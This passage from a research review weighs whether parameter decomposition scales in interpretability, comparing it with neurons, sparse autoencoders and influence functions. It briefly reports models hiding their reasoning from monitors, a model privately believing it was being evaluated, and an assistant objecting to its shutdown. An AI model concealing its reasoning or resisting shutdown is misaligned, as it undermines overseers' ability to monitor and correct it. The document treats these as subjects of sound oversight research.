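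On one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small, SWD needed a few thousand tokens to reach the accuracy that a transcoder and a modified VPD reached with about a million. These token counts exclude the solver's computation, so they do not measure the full difference in compute. Results were similar on the matrix from Qwen3.5-27B.

When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, errors built up and the cross-entropy was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. The whole procedure used 20.6 million tokens, and the result was about as accurate as a similarly sparse model they had trained from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens.

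SWD's parts also reproduced particular behaviors, such as choosing the right pronoun, with fewer connections than the parts from the other methods. That comparison favors SWD because its parts have few connections by design. All of its parts stay on for every input until a researcher picks the ones that matter for a task. SWD is a useful alternative for studying circuits, but the fact that it needs little compute is not evidence that VPD can scale.

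### When cost explains a missing result

VPD's announcement called the approach nearly ready for use "at scale", whereas Vigouroux and Sharkey described scaling it up as "a costly and risky endeavor". For a model like Qwen-3-8B, both descriptions could be right. A company could afford one run at $47,000, but 20 tuning runs would cost almost $1 million, and far more if training has to be longer. Nobody has a list of the model's true mechanisms, so it might be unclear whether a bad result came from the settings or the method. Full decomposition may be untried at this size simply because it is expensive.

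Nobody has published a full VPD decomposition of a model three or ten times the size of VPD's test model, and cost is a poor explanation for this. The twelve-layer model in the tPD paper has 85 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices, three times as many as VPD's test model. Fully decomposing it would take about 200 GPU-hours if compute grows in proportion to size, or 600 if it grows with the square of size. For a model ten times the size of VPD's, the figures are 670 and 6,700 GPU-hours, or about $2,000 and $20,000. Researchers could have afforded this, but they may not have had enough time since VPD appeared, may have struggled with the settings, or may have tried and failed without publishing.

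For the largest models, the growth rate of compute with model size matters most. A VPD run on a trillion-parameter model would take about a million GPU-hours if compute grows in proportion to size. If it grows with the square of size, the run would take 15 billion GPU-hours, or a million GPUs running for 21 months. A method that needed that much compute would have failed to scale even if its parts were correct. APD's memory use was a failure of this kind, and rank-one subcomponents fixed it.

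More computation alone might not be enough. When Yan and colleagues ran the original version of VPD on GPT-2's matrix, it improved only after much longer training and then stopped improving before it was accurate enough to compare with the other methods. A version trained instead to reproduce the matrix's own output reached that accuracy. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' suspicion that training on the model's final predictions causes much of VPD's difficulty.

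## Whether interpretable neurons make learned decompositions unnecessary

Researchers might drop parameter decomposition before anyone finds out whether it scales. Researchers developed it partly because neurons seemed to be poor units for explaining a network. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers disputed this, using much larger models than VPD's. Two of the main publications came from Goodfire, where VPD was developed.

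### Neurons as a ready-made decomposition

Splitting an MLP layer into neurons is already a parameter decomposition. Each neuron has its own column in the output weight matrix, and setting all the other columns to zero leaves a rank-one matrix. These rank-one matrices add up exactly to the original, and finding them requires no training. The input weight matrix splits by rows in the same way.

The quality of this decomposition depends partly on how many neurons are active at once. Splitting W, the matrix from the first section, by columns worked well only for inputs with a single nonzero entry. If those inputs are the activations of a layer with two neurons, only one neuron can be active at a time. The quality also depends on whether people can tell what each neuron does.

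In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that interpretable neurons usually can make learned decompositions unnecessary. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. This circuit became the original example of superposition. In the essay, Cammarata calls that interpretation a mistake, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from the combination.

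Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, which Cammarata now blames on the model's architecture and on weak interpretability tools. With newer architectural features, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

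The essay's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two *poles*. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

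Much of the remaining mixing follows a pattern that Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*. A neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on its percentages, which depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If these results hold up, researchers can already study neurons in models about 15,000 times the size of the one VPD decomposed.

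### Tests on a model with 35 billion parameters

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a *router* that chooses a few of them for each token.

When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

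Like APD, this test simultaneously removes everything it labels unimportant, so it would miss weak activations that cancel each other out. An adversarial search like VPD's would show whether this happens.

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They then used these connections to group its activations into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This approach can reveal that a neuron serves the same purpose in texts that look unrelated, though they accept that some neurons do have several purposes.

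AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. This repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
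- The descriptions were used to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the weakest evidence, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about a neuron's topic. The simulation is a stricter test, since it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token. The new text is harder to dismiss, because a description that only summarized known examples would not usually lead to examples that activate the neuron more strongly. None of these tests shows how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

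### A smaller share of neurons, but more of them

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found how many neurons had to stay on to keep loss from rising more than 2.9 percent.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
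|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a complete account of one token in the largest Gemma model would have to cover 286,000 neurons.

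inneratom-ai also found that the figure for Goodfire's test model leaves something out. Each layer has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues did not prune it. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12 percent for the same rise in loss, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

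VPD's descriptions are much shorter. Its four-layer model has 12,288 neurons, while VPD used an average of 205 subcomponents per position, including those for attention. Matching that count with neurons would mean removing more than 98 percent of them. The comparison is rough because keeping only VPD's 205 subcomponents raised the loss by about 8 percent, not 2.9 percent. A fairer test of whether learning the subcomponents is worth the effort would be to prune the same model's neurons until its loss rose by 8 percent.

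However, a short description is not always the most useful one. Someone investigating a single behavior may only need to find a few relevant neurons, which they can do without decomposing the model first.

### Three objections to neurons

Researchers also gave up on neurons for reasons besides the number active at once. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, tested three of these reasons by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire.

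One objection was that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention "John". In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

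Another objection was that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The last objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap partly agree. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact. Editing a fact this way is less convenient than changing a single part would be. In VPD's small model, changing one subcomponent removed most of the model's ability to predict German, although that is a different task.

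Neurons also did fairly well in practical tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used them to detect harmful text without training examples. They generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering a model's behavior with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models.

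People might have hoped to use parameter decomposition for these jobs, but neurons already work for them in models with billions of parameters. The tests did not include VPD, so they cannot show whether VPD or neurons would do better on the same model.

### Whether anyone can read the connections

To explain a network, we need to know how its parts affect each other as well as what each part does. If one part writes along a direction that a later part reads, we can use the weights to calculate the overlap between the two directions. This overlap, sometimes called a *virtual weight*, gives the strength of the connection, but some of these connections have no useful function.

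Suppose three parts write to only two activations, along directions spaced evenly around a circle. Three later parts read along the same directions, and the computation needs only the three connections between matching parts, which have a strength of 1. Because the directions overlap, there are also six connections with a strength of −0.5 between unrelated parts. Researchers call these *interference weights*. An earlier note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, describes them as real connections that are "essentially noise".

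Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They used a transcoder for the MLP layer, then wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and predictions, which produced about 331 million virtual weights.

One of these connects the token "IN" to "utions". It is the largest direct connection from "IN" to any prediction, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection changes the model's predictions, it makes them worse. Someone who read the largest weights first would start with this one, which is pure interference.

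Turner and colleagues therefore gave each connection two scores. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its *helpfulness* is how much removing it would raise the loss. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but in the middle of the range, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together. They then removed the least effective connections and measured the loss:

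| Connections kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Even the last row leaves 17 times as many connections as the model had parameters. Keeping only 1 percent of the connections, roughly the original number of parameters, made the model's predictions much worse. A better way to choose which connections to remove might not help much, because nearly half of the sampled connections had a positive average effect. Accepting a loss of 10 percent of the total benefit might make about 2.4 percent of the connections enough, but that is still 8 million for a single layer.

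Interference is a problem for neurons as well as for parameter decomposition, because neurons in different layers also communicate through a list of activations with far fewer entries than there are neurons. Turner and colleagues expect the parts found by APD and VPD to have similar interference. VPD's ablations can show that a part does not matter on a given input, but they do not produce a list of connections that holds for every input.

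The result may not carry over to larger models. The tiny model's loss was still falling when training ended, and some of the transcoder's features had several meanings. Turner and colleagues suspect that they were using the wrong parts, since the same computation can need many connections between the parts in one set but few between those in another. If so, it could still make sense to learn a new set of parts even when every neuron has a good description.

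### Attention and unfamiliar text

Neurons exist only in MLP layers, but a third of the decomposed weights in VPD's test model belong to attention layers, where the ready-made units are heads. Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to rely on heads or neurons because neither always corresponds to a single interpretable computation. Using VPD, they found behaviors spread over several heads, a problem that better descriptions of neurons do not solve. Neurons might therefore replace parameter decomposition in MLP layers but not in attention layers.

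The two approaches could also turn out to agree. VPD can learn subcomponents that each match one neuron, and it should often do so if single neurons are a network's mechanisms. Researchers could check how many of VPD's subcomponents read from or write to mainly one neuron. A low number would be inconclusive, because VPD favors short descriptions and might merge neurons that are usually active together. The test would also need a modern model, since Cammarata credits both newer models and better tools for the improvement in language models, and most parameter decomposition has used small or old models.

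Critics have also asked how far the results on neurons depend on the text used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is supposed to help people predict unexpected behavior, so explaining familiar text is not enough. The post suggests testing neurons on:

- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself;
- gibberish;
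- rare tokens that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasize in training;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

A model could fail badly on such text, and so lose a rare but important ability, while its average loss barely changed. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and pruning raises it by 2.9 percent, or 0.058. If all of that rise fell on 1 percent of the tokens, their loss would go up by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token would typically fall by a factor of about 330.

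Tigges and colleagues partly answer this criticism by going beyond the examples in their collection and writing text to activate neurons more strongly. But this tests single neurons, not whether the whole explanation still works in an unfamiliar situation. The same criticism applies to VPD, whose results come from the Pile.

### What the neuron work says about Goodfire's priorities

Goodfire published VPD in May 2026 and the two pieces on neurons in October and November. Cammarata criticizes methods that train a second model and study it instead of the original, and Tigges and colleagues present neurons as a way to avoid a "learned proxy". The timing and these arguments could give the impression that Goodfire had changed its mind.

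However, none of the five people who wrote the neuron paper is among the eight who wrote the VPD paper. Companies often support competing approaches, especially when nobody knows which will work. The VPD researchers released a revised version of their paper in October, so they had not abandoned the method when the essay appeared. The criticism of learned proxies applies less directly to VPD than to sparse autoencoders, because VPD's parts must add up to the original weights. VPD does, however, need a large second network to determine which parts matter.

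Outside interest could affect what Goodfire does next. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A buyer that wanted the neuron research might put more people on it and fewer on VPD, which would not be evidence about whether VPD scales.

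### How work can stop without a test

Anthropic's change of priorities shows how this could happen on a larger scale. In the December update, Lindsey explains that with the turn from complete explanations to safety work within 18 months, the team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that models leave unstated and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, along with basic research on how models think and generalize.

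Recent models have made this more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers who want to catch misbehavior in these models need tools that work on them now. A method that has decomposed a 67-million-parameter model doesn't help them much, even if it would work on a frontier model in five years.

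Other methods can already do some of this work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

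Describing a model's activations does not explain how its weights produce them. The training also does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. But a description may be enough for someone who only needs a warning that a model suspects it is being tested. Such descriptions could replace parameter decomposition for monitoring, even if parameter decomposition remains the better approach for editing weights or explaining attention.

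Few people work on parameter decomposition, so it could end without the whole field deciding to abandon it. If several of them switched to studying neurons or to monitoring, there might be nobody left to tune VPD for a larger model. Full decompositions of models with billions of parameters are expensive, and a funder who wants results within 18 months has little reason to pay for one.

The calculation from the second section shows how much it matters whether anyone tried. With a median wait of 24 months, it gave a 20 percent probability that the method can scale if there is still no result after 48 months. Now allow for some chance that researchers left before making a serious attempt, for reasons unrelated to whether the method works. These numbers are again illustrative:

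| Chance that researchers left before a serious attempt | Probability that the method can scale |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 48% |

If researchers left because their unpublished attempts at larger scale went badly, the lower estimate would be closer to the truth. But neither Anthropic's change of direction nor Google DeepMind's earlier one, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, came from a failed attempt to scale VPD. Both teams had worked mainly with activation-based methods.

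Researchers can return to an approach after most of the field has moved on, as they have with neurons. In 2023, a rater scored neurons in a small Anthropic model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. Researchers increasingly turned to learned features instead. Three years later, newer models and better tools have made neurons a serious option again.

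## Two earlier methods: sparse autoencoders and influence functions

Like neurons, sparse autoencoders and influence functions are approaches that recovered from poor early results. Sparse autoencoders had poor results on a small language model in 2022 and were applied to GPT-4 a year and a half later. Influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a model's output, seemed to break down in deep networks, and it took more than six years before they were applied to a large language model. These histories give some idea of what a method's age and early failures can predict.

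### From toy data to GPT-4 in 18 months

The record of sparse autoencoders starts in December 2022 with Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did the work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They made artificial activations by adding a few directions at a time from a known list, which had twice as many directions as the activations had dimensions. A simple autoencoder recovered nearly all of the directions, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary. Sharkey and Braun later developed APD.

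The results were much less clear on a six-layer language model with a width of 256. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features, much as separate runs of VPD often find different subcomponents. In June 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* still described the technique as "struggling on real models", although a recent update had shown promise on extremely small ones.

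Sharkey later blamed some of the trouble on ordinary mistakes. The autoencoders probably needed more training, and the team had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, which made good settings harder to find. Neither mistake was a flaw in the central idea, but the early results would have looked the same if the idea had been wrong.

Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, got better results with sparse autoencoders on small language models in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, 17 months after the toy-data report, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 in June. The table compares this progress with that of parameter decomposition at similar ages.

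| Months since the first toy result | Sparse autoencoders | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | Toy data and extremely small language models | Toy networks |
| 9 to 10 | Small language models, including one with a single layer of 512 neurons | GPT-2 small, on two sentences |
| 16 to 18 | Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 | Nearly all of a 67-million-parameter model |
| 20 to 21 | A public demo on Llama-3-8B | One matrix of Qwen-3-8B |

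At ten months, parameter decomposition was not obviously behind sparse autoencoders. It fell behind over the next eight months, but by less than the model names suggest. The GPT-4 autoencoder replaced the activations of one layer, while VPD split every attention and MLP matrix in its model. ASPD's work on single matrices is closer to what the GPT-4 autoencoder did.

Sparse autoencoders are also easier to scale. A researcher can run the model once, save the activations from one layer and train the autoencoder on them. VPD has to run the model forward and backward several times at every training step. The time it took to scale sparse autoencoders is therefore a poor guide to how long VPD should take.

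The Conjecture team had expected scaling to be much harder. It had weak evidence that its small model had more than 100,000 features, about 400 per dimension, and warned that extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because readers took it too seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method to large models without finding every feature in every layer, and the warning could still be right about the cost of doing so.

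### Disappointment after reaching scale

Some researchers were disappointed as soon as the Claude 3 Sonnet results appeared. *EIS XIII* compared the results with predictions made beforehand. A prediction made with probability p earned 1 − p points if it came true and lost p points if it did not, so well-calibrated predictions should average zero. The total was −0.74, a mild disappointment, about the same as the loss from one failed prediction made at 74 percent. The review's more serious criticism was that Anthropic had shown selected examples but had not shown that the features helped people find and fix problems better than other tools did.

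In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a direct test of that kind of usefulness. They used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. They compared the autoencoders with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations.

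The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. One using about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably lost some relevant information.

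The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers then removed. Removing these differences may have made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probes might otherwise have learned to rely on them.

Smith and colleagues would not have changed direction because of this test alone, but other groups had found similar problems when they tried to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple alternatives could match autoencoders on several detection and data-checking tasks. The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. It also admitted that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones, even after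 more than two years of work by much of the field.

Later tests gave reason to doubt that the features were real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data with known features, as the Conjecture team had, but their autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that autoencoders often got similar scores on trained models and on models with random weights. This is also a reason to be cautious about the readability scores for VPD and ASPD.

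Goodfire's history with autoencoders is harder to interpret. In September 2024, the company released a chat demo that let users change Llama-3-8B's behavior by adjusting features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reported that some features were easy to use this way, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. A note added in February 2026 said the company had deprecated the demo and its programming interface, but gave no reason. Companies retire old demos for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that Goodfire was disappointed with autoencoders.

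Researchers still work with sparse autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which accompanied the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, calls it reasonable to keep working on better autoencoders but not to assume that current ones are good. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to measure the effects of editing Gemma and Qwen. The technique did scale, and its main problem has been that other tools are often better for the jobs people want done. Parameter decomposition could have the same problem even if somebody applies it to a frontier model.

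### How influence functions came to look like a failure

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an idea from 1970s statistics to deep learning. They wanted to know how a model's prediction would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without each example would take far too long, so they estimated the effect:

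```
influence of z on the loss at z_test  =  − ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training example z changes with the weights. The *Hessian* H measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse converts this gradient into a change in the weights. The gradient at the test example converts this into a change in the test loss. The formula describes the effect of counting z slightly more in training, so dividing by −n, where n is the number of training examples, estimates the effect of removing z.

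A model with a single weight θ shows how this works. Suppose it always outputs θ and learns from ten numbers, nine that average 2 and one equal to 12. With a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each number x, the best θ is the average, 3. The curvature is 1 and the gradient at 12 is 3 − 12 = −9, so removing the 12 should change θ by about −9/10, or −0.9. The true change is −1, because the other nine numbers average 2.

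Koh and Liang found that influence function estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple handwritten-digit classifier, and the estimates also worked for a small neural network. The mathematics assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but large networks usually meet neither condition.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. For the digit image that each network handled worst, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.95 in a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.83 in one with 44,000 and only 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The smallest network's correlation fell to 0.41 without *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

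Influence functions appear to get worse with scale in these results, but Basu and colleagues also noticed a problem with the retraining they used as the correct answer. When they trained the ImageNet model a little longer without removing any images, its loss on one test image changed by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. Depth was also not the only factor, since ResNet-50's correlation was 0.46 on a different set of small images.

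### A repair that changed the question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. Two were errors in the calculation, and these were usually small. The other three arose because the formula and retraining answer different questions:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution, because a large network has many good ones.
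- Researchers add a number λ, called *damping*, to the curvature so that they can invert it. This favors solutions close to the current weights.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so training them again partly measures the effect of extra training.

Bae and colleagues therefore proposed another target, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It is the change in the weights from raising the loss on one example while keeping both the weights and the model's predictions on its training data close to their current values. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with each target on handwritten digits.

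| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

In the one-weight example, damping of 1 halves the estimated change from −0.9 to −0.45. This is a good approximation of the PBRF, which is −0.47, but a poor one of the true effect of retraining, which is −1.

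Bae and colleagues chose the PBRF to fit what the formula calculates, so the high correlations are less surprising than they look. The correlations show that the formula approximates the PBRF accurately, but not that the PBRF is worth knowing. Bae and colleagues argue that it is useful for finding influential or mislabeled examples. There is still no reliable way to estimate what a model would be like if it had never seen a particular document.

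The next advance was mainly computational. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, about 170 times the previous record of 300 million. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated that matrix using two matrices with a million entries each, then corrected the strengths of the resulting directions. This was about as accurate as the older procedure and far faster. They also saved computation by reusing the training gradients for dozens of questions.

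The larger models gave more interesting results. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced a response in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared words such as "continue" with the response but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts included a science fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

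However, Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF rather than retraining, and they did not test how well the PBRF describes what happens in training. They analyzed only MLP layers and searched only part of the training data. They applied the method to a large model 77 months after Koh and Liang's paper, but with a narrower aim.

### Where influence functions stand in 2026

The new interpretation is now standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, reports that the original form performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the alternative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the same interpretation to weight each example when steering a model's activations.

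Researchers have also begun to test whether influence functions select the relevant training examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models, one on all the data and one without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly in cases where only the first model had learned the pattern or fact.

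On average they did, but the results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the right pattern. The figure was at most 30 percent for words such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search reached 100 percent, and at most 35 percent for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top examples for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. These examples may still have helped the model learn the fact, so a low score does not prove the estimates were wrong.

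Predicting the effects of changing the training data is a harder test for influence functions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies have found influence estimates can be a weak guide to what happens when researchers remove examples from a language model's training data or give them more weight. Predicting these effects was close to the method's original purpose. Influence functions have recovered as a way to search for relevant training data, but not as a dependable substitute for retraining.

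### Why two cases cannot give a base rate

Using these histories to estimate how long parameter decomposition should take would settle little, because the formula from the second section gives different results depending on which history we use. If the typical wait is 17 months, as for sparse autoencoders, the probability that the method can scale falls from 50 to 29 percent after 22 months without a result. If the typical wait is 77 months, as for influence functions, the probability falls only to 45 percent.

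We also can't use these cases to estimate how often methods succeed, because we chose both partly for having reached large models. Choosing methods that way gives a success rate of 100 percent, whatever the true rate is. Two methods would be far too few even if we picked them at random. If only 22 percent of methods succeeded, both would be successes about one time in 20. A useful comparison would start with every interpretability method proposed in a given year, including those quietly dropped, and treat the ones still in progress as censored.

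Staffing differs too. Smith and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as a major investment by much of the interpretability community, whereas only a few people work on parameter decomposition. A method with few researchers may still recover. Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse worked on both the reinterpretation of influence functions and their scaling to models with 52 billion parameters, although the scaling work also had the support of a company with its own large models.

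Computing power is another difference. Koh and Liang tested their method on networks with thousands of parameters. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours just to check influence estimates by retraining. By the estimate in the section on costs, that would be enough for about eight VPD runs on a model ten times the size of the one VPD decomposed.

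Researchers in 2026 can also use AI for some of the work. Sindlinger and colleagues used Claude models to help write code and plot results, though they designed the experiments themselves. If such help lets a small team try more settings in a month, a month of unsuccessful work is stronger evidence against VPD than it was against influence functions in 2020.
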